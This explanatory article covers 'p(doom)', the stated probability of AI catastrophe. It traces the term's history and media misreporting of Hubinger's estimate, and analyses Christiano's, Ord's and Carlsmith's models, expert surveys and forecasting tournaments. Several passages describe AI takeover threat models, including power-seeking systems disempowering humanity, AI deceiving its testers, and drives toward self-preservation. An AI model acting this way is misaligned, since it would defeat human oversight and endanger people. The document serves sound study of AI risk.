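# P(doom): stating a personal probability of AI catastrophe

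## Where p(doom) came from and who has stated what

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. The "p" is the usual symbol for probability, so someone who says "my p(doom) is 20%" thinks there is about a one-in-five chance of an AI catastrophe. Most people who use the term mean an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some mean only literal extinction, according to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The word "doom" misleadingly suggests that the outcome is inevitable. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* defines the number as the chance that a catastrophe happens, whether or not anyone could have prevented it.

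A p(doom) is a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A person with a credence of 20% is about as confident of the catastrophe as of drawing a red ball from a bag in which one ball in five is red. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate the odds from past cases, as an insurer does with floods, and two careful people who know the same facts may still differ. Nor can a p(doom) be tested the way a weather forecaster's credences can be checked against a few hundred days of weather. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to check, and if it doesn't, that single outcome is consistent with a credence of either 5% or 60%. According to Scribner's article, there is "no scientific way" to determine the odds.

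### The history of the term

The programmer Tim Tyler was apparently the first to use the expression, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss reasoning and the risks of AI. In a 2010 comment there, which readers voted down to a score of minus four, he used it again to attack the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Tyler argued that the institute had a motive to exaggerate the danger because it lived on donations from people who hoped it would help save the world. He advised anyone interested in "DOOM, or p(DOOM)" to consult somebody else.

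Tyler also argued that the people most convinced of a high p(doom) are the most likely to join such an organisation, so its members' estimates will run high even if they are all sincere. This is a fair account of a selection effect, and it bears on every list of p(doom) figures compiled since.

People kept asking for probabilities without using the term. The *'x-risk' directory* on gwern.net includes a series of interviews on AI risk that Alexander Kruel conducted between 2011 and 2013. The term turns up again in late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in one of a set of dialogues with MIRI. LessWrong readers who searched for uses in between found none. Shah may have coined it independently, or people may already have been using it in private.

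The term spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, while well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were beginning to warn publicly about AI. In July 2023 Australia's ABC News introduced p(doom) to its readers, saying it had started as a dark in-joke. On 6 December 2023 Kevin Roose wrote about it in the *New York Times* under the headline "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". After that, an interviewer could ask almost anyone for their p(doom).

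Many people credit the term to Yudkowsky, probably the best-known pessimist about AI. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* records its writer's surprise at hearing him complain about a term the writer had assumed was his. Yudkowsky says that other people "invented" p(doom) and that he wishes they would stop using it.

### September 2026

The largest burst of public attention so far began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in building a language model. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work) and "gambling with our lives".

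According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. He said researchers see the hazard and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* quotes the most widely repeated line, that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which gives a deadline but no probability.

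The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment science, or making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. He replied within a day that Coxon was correct, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. As p(doom) statements go, this is a good one because it has an event (AI kills all humans), a deadline (about 2036) and a lower bound, and is labeled as a personal view.

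News coverage began to lose those details almost immediately. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the lower bound in its headline but left out the deadline. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed "more than 10%" to 10%. Her summary kept Hubinger's view that current risks are low, but it applied the number to a future "without proper safeguards", a condition missing from the sentence he posted. McGreevy's (2026) Fox Business article, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, also had a page title saying that a senior official "admits" the risk is greater than 10 percent, which makes his estimate sound like an established fact. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, wrote "within the decade",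 which a reader could take to mean by 2030 or by 2036.

The worst error is in the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. It attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon and combines it with Coxon's deadline, producing an estimate that neither man gave. The change of date makes a large difference, because someone who expects dangerous systems to arrive late in the period can think extinction more than 10% likely by 2036 but very unlikely by 2030. The list of key points directly below the headline credits the figure to Hubinger and gives the right period.

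Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence.

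Lichtenberg doubts that the argument was new and suggests that the timing mattered, since American opinion had turned sharply against data centres earlier in the year. He also cites the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep meeting it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the 100 million views are no reason to change one's own estimate in either direction. Hubinger's statement is some reason to do so, since he works on the problem, but it is one person's estimate and was just as informative before it went viral.

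### Who has stated what

The table below gives thirteen people's figures, with the event, deadline and condition for each. A figure with a condition is a conditional probability, the chance of the event if the condition holds. Most of the entries come from Wikipedia's list of p(doom) values as it stood in late 2026, checked where possible against the speaker's words. "Not given" means that the public lists omit that detail, though the speaker may well have supplied it in the original interview.

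| Person | Figure | Date | Event and deadline | Condition | Speaker's words, or remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% to 99.999999% | Not given | Doom within 100 years | Not given | Scribner has 99.99% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of MIRI | Over 95% | Not given | Not given | Not given | Co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Geoffrey Irving, has worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 50% | October 2026 | Doom, no deadline | Someone creates superintelligence | Reflects his "personal uncertainty", in Wikipedia's note |
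| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Broad bad outcome, no deadline | Not given | "things go really, really badly" |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | 20% | July 2023 | Broad bad outcome | Not given | "it turns out catastrophic" |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | 10–20% | Not given | Not given | Not given | Scribner has about 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | 10–20% | August 2026 | Not given | Not given | Calls all such numbers "a wild guess" |
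| Lina Khan, former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission | About 15% | Not given | Not given | Not given | |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | None | "I personally think" |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 5–50% | October 2026 | Includes humans dooming themselves with AI as a cause | Not given | "Depending on the definition of doom" |
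| Jacob Hilton, Alignment Research Center | 1–10% | Not given | Extinction by 2100 | None | From an interview with AI Impacts |
| Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta | Under 0.01% | April 2024 | Not given | Not given | "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out" |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | "Over 0%" | October 2025 | Not given | Not given | "Big enough to take seriously" |

The second column doesn't rank these people by how worried they are, because their figures cover different things. Amodei's 25% is higher than Hubinger's figure, but it covers anything that goes "really, really badly", at any time, while Hubinger's covers only the death of every human being within ten years. Hubinger may well be the more worried of the two. Irving's 50% applies only if someone creates superintelligence, so his overall figure could be a good deal lower, depending on how likely he thinks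 that is.

AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence* records both the event and the deadline for Hilton's figure, which makes it easy to use. Unusually, Bengio mentioned some of the estimates behind his figure: a 50% chance of AI reaching human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn it against humanity at scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else, perhaps the chance that humanity survives the attempt. Hinton took other people's opinions into account in his 10–20%, and his number is higher without them.

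The exact digits mean very little in extremely high or low estimates. Yampolskiy's estimates of the chance of escaping doom range from one in a thousand to one in a hundred million. These differ by a factor of 100,000, but no evidence about AI could distinguish between them. LeCun's "under 0.01%" comes from a comparison with an asteroid. More recently, Scribner reports, he has said that any guess is a wild one and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is a much weaker claim, because many people think nuclear war is far more likely than a deadly asteroid. Someone could agree with it while holding a p(doom) well above 0.01%.

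### Checking a public list

These numbers circulate mainly through three collections. Wikipedia has a table of 39 people. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, keeps a page of figures, and Scribner's article links to it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz passes on new statements in his newsletter about AI, and gave his own p(doom) as 70% in September 2025. All three are useful for finding out that a person said something, but readers have to open the source to learn what the person said, which can be surprising.

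Wikipedia's table lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, at roughly 5–50%, dated 23 May 2025. That is the day an editor retrieved the source, a 2011 question-and-answer session on LessWrong, so a fourteen-year-old answer looks like a view formed after ChatGPT. The entry for Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also uses the retrieval date, but the error is harmless there because the editor looked up the podcast two days after its release.

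The entry for Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has a bigger problem, because its "10–90%" comes from his description of other people's overconfidence. In 2022, he wrote about a scenario in which companies develop transformative AI very soon, and said he had little sympathy for anyone "highly confident" that an AI takeover would or would not happen in that scenario. He defined "highly confident" as giving odds under 10% or over 90%. He may have had a narrower estimate of his own, but the passage doesn't give one.

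Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, are both listed at ">0%". That figure would also fit Yampolskiy and LeCun. It excludes only people who are certain that nothing can go wrong, like the investor Marc Andreessen, who is listed at 0%. Altman said the risk was big enough to take seriously, and Hassabis said it was "worth researching really carefully". These statements are more informative than ">0%", but neither converts into a percentage, so it would be better to leave both men's figures blank.

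Other entries give a real number for an unclear event. The podcaster Lex Fridman gave his p(doom) as about 10% in June 2025. According to a footnote in Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Fridman apparently uses the term for the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the future. If he still meant that a year and a half later, his 10% is a milder view than Hubinger's, although a table sorted by number would list them next to each other. Paul Christiano's "50%" likewise covers only one of several outcomes he estimated separately.

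Errors like these are easier to fix than the choice of people. Thirteen of the 39 people in Wikipedia's table have a single figure or range at 50% or above. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability was 5% that within a century humans would go extinct or suffer a similarly severe, permanent loss of control over their future. People are in the table because they are famous, work on AI risk, or were asked by an interviewer, not because they were sampled from any group. At least four of the entries cite Liron Shapira's show *Doom Debates*, which regularly includes a question about the guest's p(doom). Two of those four are at 85%, and one of the others is a live streamer.

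The bias in Wikipedia's list may not all be upward. Andreessen's estimate of zero is included because he is a prominent investor with a striking opinion, and the head of an AI company has commercial reasons to choose his words carefully. People who hold middling views or think the question is too vague to answer are most likely to be missing, since "I don't know" rarely makes a headline and is hard to put in a table. The list also has figures for fewer than a dozen people who work at frontier AI companies, while more than 1,100 employees of such companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development.

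## Specifying the event and arguing to a number

A p(doom) is usable only if it comes with an outcome, a deadline and a condition. The outcome may be extinction, the death of most people, disempowerment (humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive) or a lesser catastrophe. The deadline may be 2036, 2100 or the end of time. The condition is whatever the speaker assumes, for example that someone builds AGI (an AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work) or that governments keep their present policies.

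King lists some of the things people mean by p(doom): the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade or so, the chance that it does so in the next century or two, and the chance that everyone dies soon after AGI, or soon after superintelligence, is created. Each reading leads to a different argument. Someone who rejects a high ten-year figure may only doubt that AGI is near. If the figure assumes that superintelligence has arrived, the dispute has to be about whether people could control it.

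### The outcome

A LessWrong reader commenting on King's post invented a short conversation to show how the word "doom" misleads. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that AI will very probably take control from humanity. Bob asks why AIs would kill everyone, and says his is 5%. He thinks disempowerment is 95% likely, but he doesn't count it as doom, and he accepts it in exchange for having AI. Alice concludes that Bob expects humanity to stay in charge. They agree almost exactly about what will happen but never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether losing control would be acceptable.

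Real estimates can also differ this much. One participant in a 2023 forecasting study put his p(doom) at 20–30% and his probability of literal extinction below 5%. Most of his p(doom) comes from futures in which people lose power but survive, possibly with pleasant lives.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) avoids the confusion by defining "x-risk" as extinction caused by AI, though most writers use the term for any existential catastrophe. He is too uncertain to argue for a particular figure, but he calculates that lowering the probability by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This calculation is valid because the outcome he defines is the death of all eight billion people. The same calculation with Alice's 90% would overcount deaths, because her figure includes futures where most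 people survive.

### Deadlines and conditions

Two people who both say "10%" may disagree widely if one means by 2036 and the other means by 2100. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% per decade until 2100, which is about 7.4 decades away. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for that whole period is 0.9 to the power of 7.4, or about 46%, so the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is about 54%. A 10% risk by 2100, spread evenly, is only about 1.4% per decade.

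These conversions assume that the risk stays constant, which few people who worry about AI expect. If the danger is concentrated in the years around the arrival of superintelligence, someone could put the risk at 10% by 2036 and 15% by 2100 without contradiction. So we can't convert Hubinger's "more than 10% within the next decade" into a figure for the end of the century, such as the 54% that a constant 10% per decade would give.

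A conditional probability is easier to convert into an overall one. If the risk is 20% provided that someone builds superintelligence, and there is a 50% chance that someone does, the overall risk is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. This assumes no other source of risk. If weaker AI has a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe in the worlds without superintelligence, those worlds add 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percentage point, and the total becomes 11%.

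Readers can't always tell whether an estimate is conditional. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50%. This could be an unconditional forecast or the risk if someone develops such systems. Wikipedia lists it as the second.

When someone gives two figures, dividing one by the other is a useful check. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told *Doom Debates* that his p(doom) was about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 at least 9%. If the second outcome is part of the first, extinction by 2050 makes up at least three-quarters of his p(doom). A LessWrong commenter who did this division thought the share much too high, and gave figures of 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, a share of one-sixth. Buterin is therefore far more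 optimistic than the commenter overall, but almost equally worried about extinction by 2050.

### Paul Christiano's figures

Christiano, who once led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, has given one of the most careful sets of figures, and news outlets have misreported him anyway. In April 2023 he told the *Bankless* podcast that there was perhaps a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reached human level. According to Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, he also gave 10–20% for an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. Later that month he published a longer list on LessWrong, largely because people had misinterpreted the podcast. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces the list:

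| Outcome | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15%: AI systems that humans build take over. 7%: those systems don't, but they build smarter AI that does so later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11%: because of a takeover. 9%: for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22%: takeover. 9%: most humans die without a takeover. 15%: some other failure, such as a permanent dystopia |

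By "powerful AI" he means AI that makes human labour obsolete, and by "most humans" he means more than half.

The three totals overlap, so adding them would count some futures more than once. A takeover that kills most people, at 11%, is included in all three. The 46% total consists of that 11%, another 11% for takeovers that leave most people alive through the first decade, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for the other failures. So 26 of the 46 percentage points are for futures in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives. The split is approximate because Christiano did not carefully separate takeovers within ten years from later ones, though he thinks almost all of the takeover risk falls within the ten years.

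TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported in its headline that one of ChatGPT's creators "thinks there's a 50% chance". Most readers would take the doom of humanity to mean that everybody dies, though Christiano did use the word "doom" himself. His closest figure to that is 20%, which includes futures in which billions survive. Bove's headline, which gave a "10 to 20% chance" of a takeover that leaves many or most humans dead, is much closer to his view. One LessWrong reader had made the opposite mistake, believing that Christiano's figure for an irreversibly worse future was nearer 20% than 50%.

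Even Christiano describes one figure in his list inconsistently. He first gives 9% as the probability that most humans die without a takeover, but in the third total he calls it "additional extinction probability". When a reader asked about such ambiguities, he said he had assumed the two were very similar and had been imprecise.

His figures account for the efforts he expects people to make to prevent a disaster. If nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, he would raise the 15% in the first row to about 50%, and if that neglect continued indefinitely, to perhaps 80–90%. He added that it is unclear what "no effort" would mean, since companies have commercial reasons to make their products behave. The same problem affects any p(doom) that assumes policy stays as it is, because the speaker has to say whether "policy" includes companies' voluntary safety work and whether governments could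 still react to an accident.

Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. The difference between his 20% and 22% is therefore too small to matter, but the difference between 20% and 46% is meaningful because those figures are for different outcomes.

### How Ord and Carlsmith reach their numbers

Christiano lists what he believes but gives little of the argument for it. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a short argument for his estimate in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in ten from unaligned AI and about one in six from all causes.

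Ord starts with the estimate of AI researchers, who as a group thought there was roughly an even chance that within a century someone would develop AI better than humans at almost every task. He then puts the risk at about one in five if such AI does arrive in that period. He reasons that humans control the planet because of their mental abilities, so it would not be very surprising if systems that surpassed them took over, especially as the people trying to align AI find the problem hard. Multiplying the two estimates gives a total risk of about one in ten. He presents his estimates as showing the right order of magnitude and warns against reading them as precise.

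Ord's one-in-five chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives is a judgment, and a reader can replace it while accepting the rest of the argument. His even chance of AGI within the century now looks too low, because AI has advanced so quickly since 2020. Someone who raises it to 95% and keeps the one in five gets a 19% chance of catastrophe.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, breaks the argument into six premises. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would let them do. Carlsmith worries that such a system would have a reason to seek power, since power helps with nearly any goal. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and the last column shows the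 product of the probabilities so far.

| Premise, all by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
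| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises are the most contestable. On the third, Carlsmith expects that making a system safe in every possible situation would be very difficult, but developers only need it to behave safely in the situations it will encounter. He also expects testing to expose many problems before release, unless the system deceives its testers. But competition may push some developers to release systems they don't trust. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less severe than the end of human control.

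In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't give new probabilities for the premises. Greater confidence that powerful AI is coming can't explain the whole change, because the product would be only 9.9% even if the first two premises were certain and the other four stayed the same. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later premise, or given more weight to catastrophes outside the argument, for which he had originally considered adding a percentage point or two.

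A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post in which Carlsmith presented his work, objected that his 5% estimate was far too confident, since it meant being 95% sure that no such catastrophe would happen by 2070. The commenter thought the world looked headed for catastrophe unless something surprising happened. Carlsmith had never claimed that the number was very stable. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

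### The objection to multiplying many steps

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for breaking an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability, and concluding from the product that the event is unlikely. People are reluctant to call anything 98% likely, so every extra step lowers the product. Six steps at 95% multiply to 74%, six at 90% to 53%, and six at 80% to 26%. Few people could say confidently whether a premise about AI in 2070 deserves 80% or 95%, but using 95% instead of 80% for all six steps nearly triples the result.

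People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. Carlsmith's fifth premise assumes that developers have already released misaligned systems and that those systems have done enormous damage. In such a world, people have probably been handling AI badly for years, so the chance of a further failure should be higher than it looks today. Finally, a catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, someone without any strong incentive might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith accepts this last point and calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound.

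He replies to the rest that some events do require several things to go wrong, and that a person who guesses the conclusion directly may overlook this. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. He admits this is a weak test, because he already knew the answer from the longer version.

In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Nate Soares of MIRI used three similar steps and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His estimate and Carlsmith's differ by a factor of about 15 even though they use the same number of steps, so most of the disagreement must be about AI.

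Soares also thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If humanity has to succeed at six separate tasks and has an 80% chance at each, its chance of survival is 26%, so the same cautious habit that gave a low p(doom) now gives one of 74%. Whether to multiply the probabilities of the steps to disaster or the steps to safety depends on what happens by default. Listing the failures needed for a catastrophe makes sense if you think ordinary engineering will produce well-behaved AI. If you think it will produce power-seeking AI, it makes more sense to list the successes needed to avoid one.

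One reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, put P(doom) at 2.6% by multiplying five probabilities: 90% that someone builds superintelligent agents, 30% that current training methods fail to align them, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that people don't shut AI down after a near miss, and 80% that it is then able to kill or disempower everyone.

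The reviewer says that each figure assumes the earlier safeguards have failed. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment has turned out to be a hard problem, and a 70% chance that researchers solve it anyway with better methods looks high. Raising the chance that they fail from 30% to 60%, and the chance that there is no shutdown from 40% to 60%, brings the total from 2.6% to 7.8%. A list that recorded the reviewer's p(doom) as 2.6% would also leave out the larger part of it, since he gives perhaps 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as through people misusing it.

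In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates argues that ordinary estimates are misleading for a different reason. People are so unsure of each step that its true probability could be ten or a hundred times lower than their best guess, and because the probabilities are multiplied together, a single very low one makes the overall risk low. He estimates the risk at about 1.6% and thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. Even if he is right that the true risk is probably low, that doesn't justify stating a low p(doom). Someone who thinks it equally likely that the risk is 1% or 39% should say 20%, the average of the two, because each case counts in proportion to its probability.

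The number of steps does not explain why the estimate of 2.76% is low. In June 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum worked through eleven claims that Shapira uses in debates, any of which would be a reason to reject doom. He gave a 15% probability to the claim that AGI isn't coming soon, taking "soon" to mean by 2040, and 20% to the claim that aligning superintelligence is a tractable problem. Even with eleven steps, he arrived at 30.63%.

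He then multiplied that by 0.75 because past prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because expert forecasters thought the risk small, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. Together these "Bayes factors" cut the figure by 91%. A Bayes factor measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. He should have multiplied the odds by these factors, but he multiplied the probability instead. Using the odds gives 3.8%. A more serious problem is that the three discounts overlap, since the forecasters also knew about the failed prophecies and could see that the developers were continuing their work.

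In his sequel, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, he calls those discounts completely wrong. He gives his 2025 figures there as 37.5% before the discounts and 3.38% after them. His new figure before any adjustment is 42.22%, which the old discounts would have reduced to 3.8%. Nearly all of the rise from 3.38% to 17.42% therefore comes from a new way of allowing for other opinions rather than from the year's evidence. He now gives 40% of the weight to his own 42.22% and 60% to the median of 0.88% among superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

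He concedes that the 60% is largely arbitrary. His 42.22% and the superforecasters' 0.88% are also estimates of different events. The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while he estimated the chance of "doom", which he says some people extend to a permanent dictatorship. On that broader definition, a dictatorship in which nobody died would count only towards his estimate.

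## What surveys, tournaments, markets and polls report

One person's p(doom) may rest on an unusual argument or a passing low mood, so researchers have asked groups. The median estimates range from 0.38% to about 50%. Much of that spread comes from who answered and how the organisers asked the question.

### Surveys of experts

The most quoted figure comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and 2,778 of them took the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives three versions of the survey's question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random.

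| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are roughly two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. He also put that question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. The models' answers varied far less than the survey respondents', probably because the models repeat an average of what people have written, including published surveys.

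The 10% median in the middle row makes little sense next to the 5% above it. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so that outcome can't be more likely by this route than by all routes combined. AI Impacts found the same doubling in 2022. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Wording had an even larger effect on answers about timing. Respondents as a group gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same odds for every occupation only by 2116.

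Critics have focused on the survey's 15% response rate. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. She notes that surveys with such long mailing lists typically get about 10%. She adds that the invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but no risks, so worried researchers had no special reason to open it. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so the headline figure can't be due to people who already cared about AI risk.

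That answers the criticism that the sample was biased fairly well, but the survey has other weaknesses. Grace accepts that researchers' predictions are inconsistent and that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes, which suggests that extinction's share may be low. A newspaper that reports "a 5% chance of extinction" therefore omits half of the question. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but still listed the results as "coming soon" in June 2026, so the published figures predate three years of rapid progress.

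People who chose to attend events on existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026, at a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, the 59 attendees who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not only AI. Work in these fields attracts people who already think the risk is high, as Tyler argued, so the 25% is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a still higher median, in the 40–60% band, among people at a Harvard event on the subject who answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before it began.

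In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts on their beliefs and on how well they knew the field's vocabulary. The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off, and considered the catastrophic risks overstated. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The first group knew less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on.

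Field suggests that unfamiliarity keeps concern low. Low concern could just as well keep people unfamiliar, since those who find the risk implausible have little reason to read about it. Only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and the response rate was 10%. Some answers also fit neither cluster. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% agreed with both.

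### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A survey respondent may spend only a minute on the question and loses nothing by answering carelessly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tried to fix both problems with a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They made forecasts alone, then in teams, where they read one another's reasons and revised their numbers.

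The institute offered prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. It couldn't pay anyone in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for long-range questions it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and earned more for getting close. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

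| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds during four months of argument, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and felt freer to do so on questions that nobody would score for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Some participants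 blamed the format. One said he had never changed his mind in a comment thread, and another described his teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

The experts' 3% comes from an unusual group of only 29 people. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists pay a lot of attention to AI risk. Reciprocal scoring also has a weakness, because it rewards people for knowing what their peers think. Superforecasters scored better than experts, but Hadshar attributes their lead to predicting other superforecasters' answers, which may only mean that they are a small group who talk to each other a lot.

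By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on four measures of AI progress, and experts gave 24.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern in later forecasts, with superforecasters and the general public underestimating progress the most.

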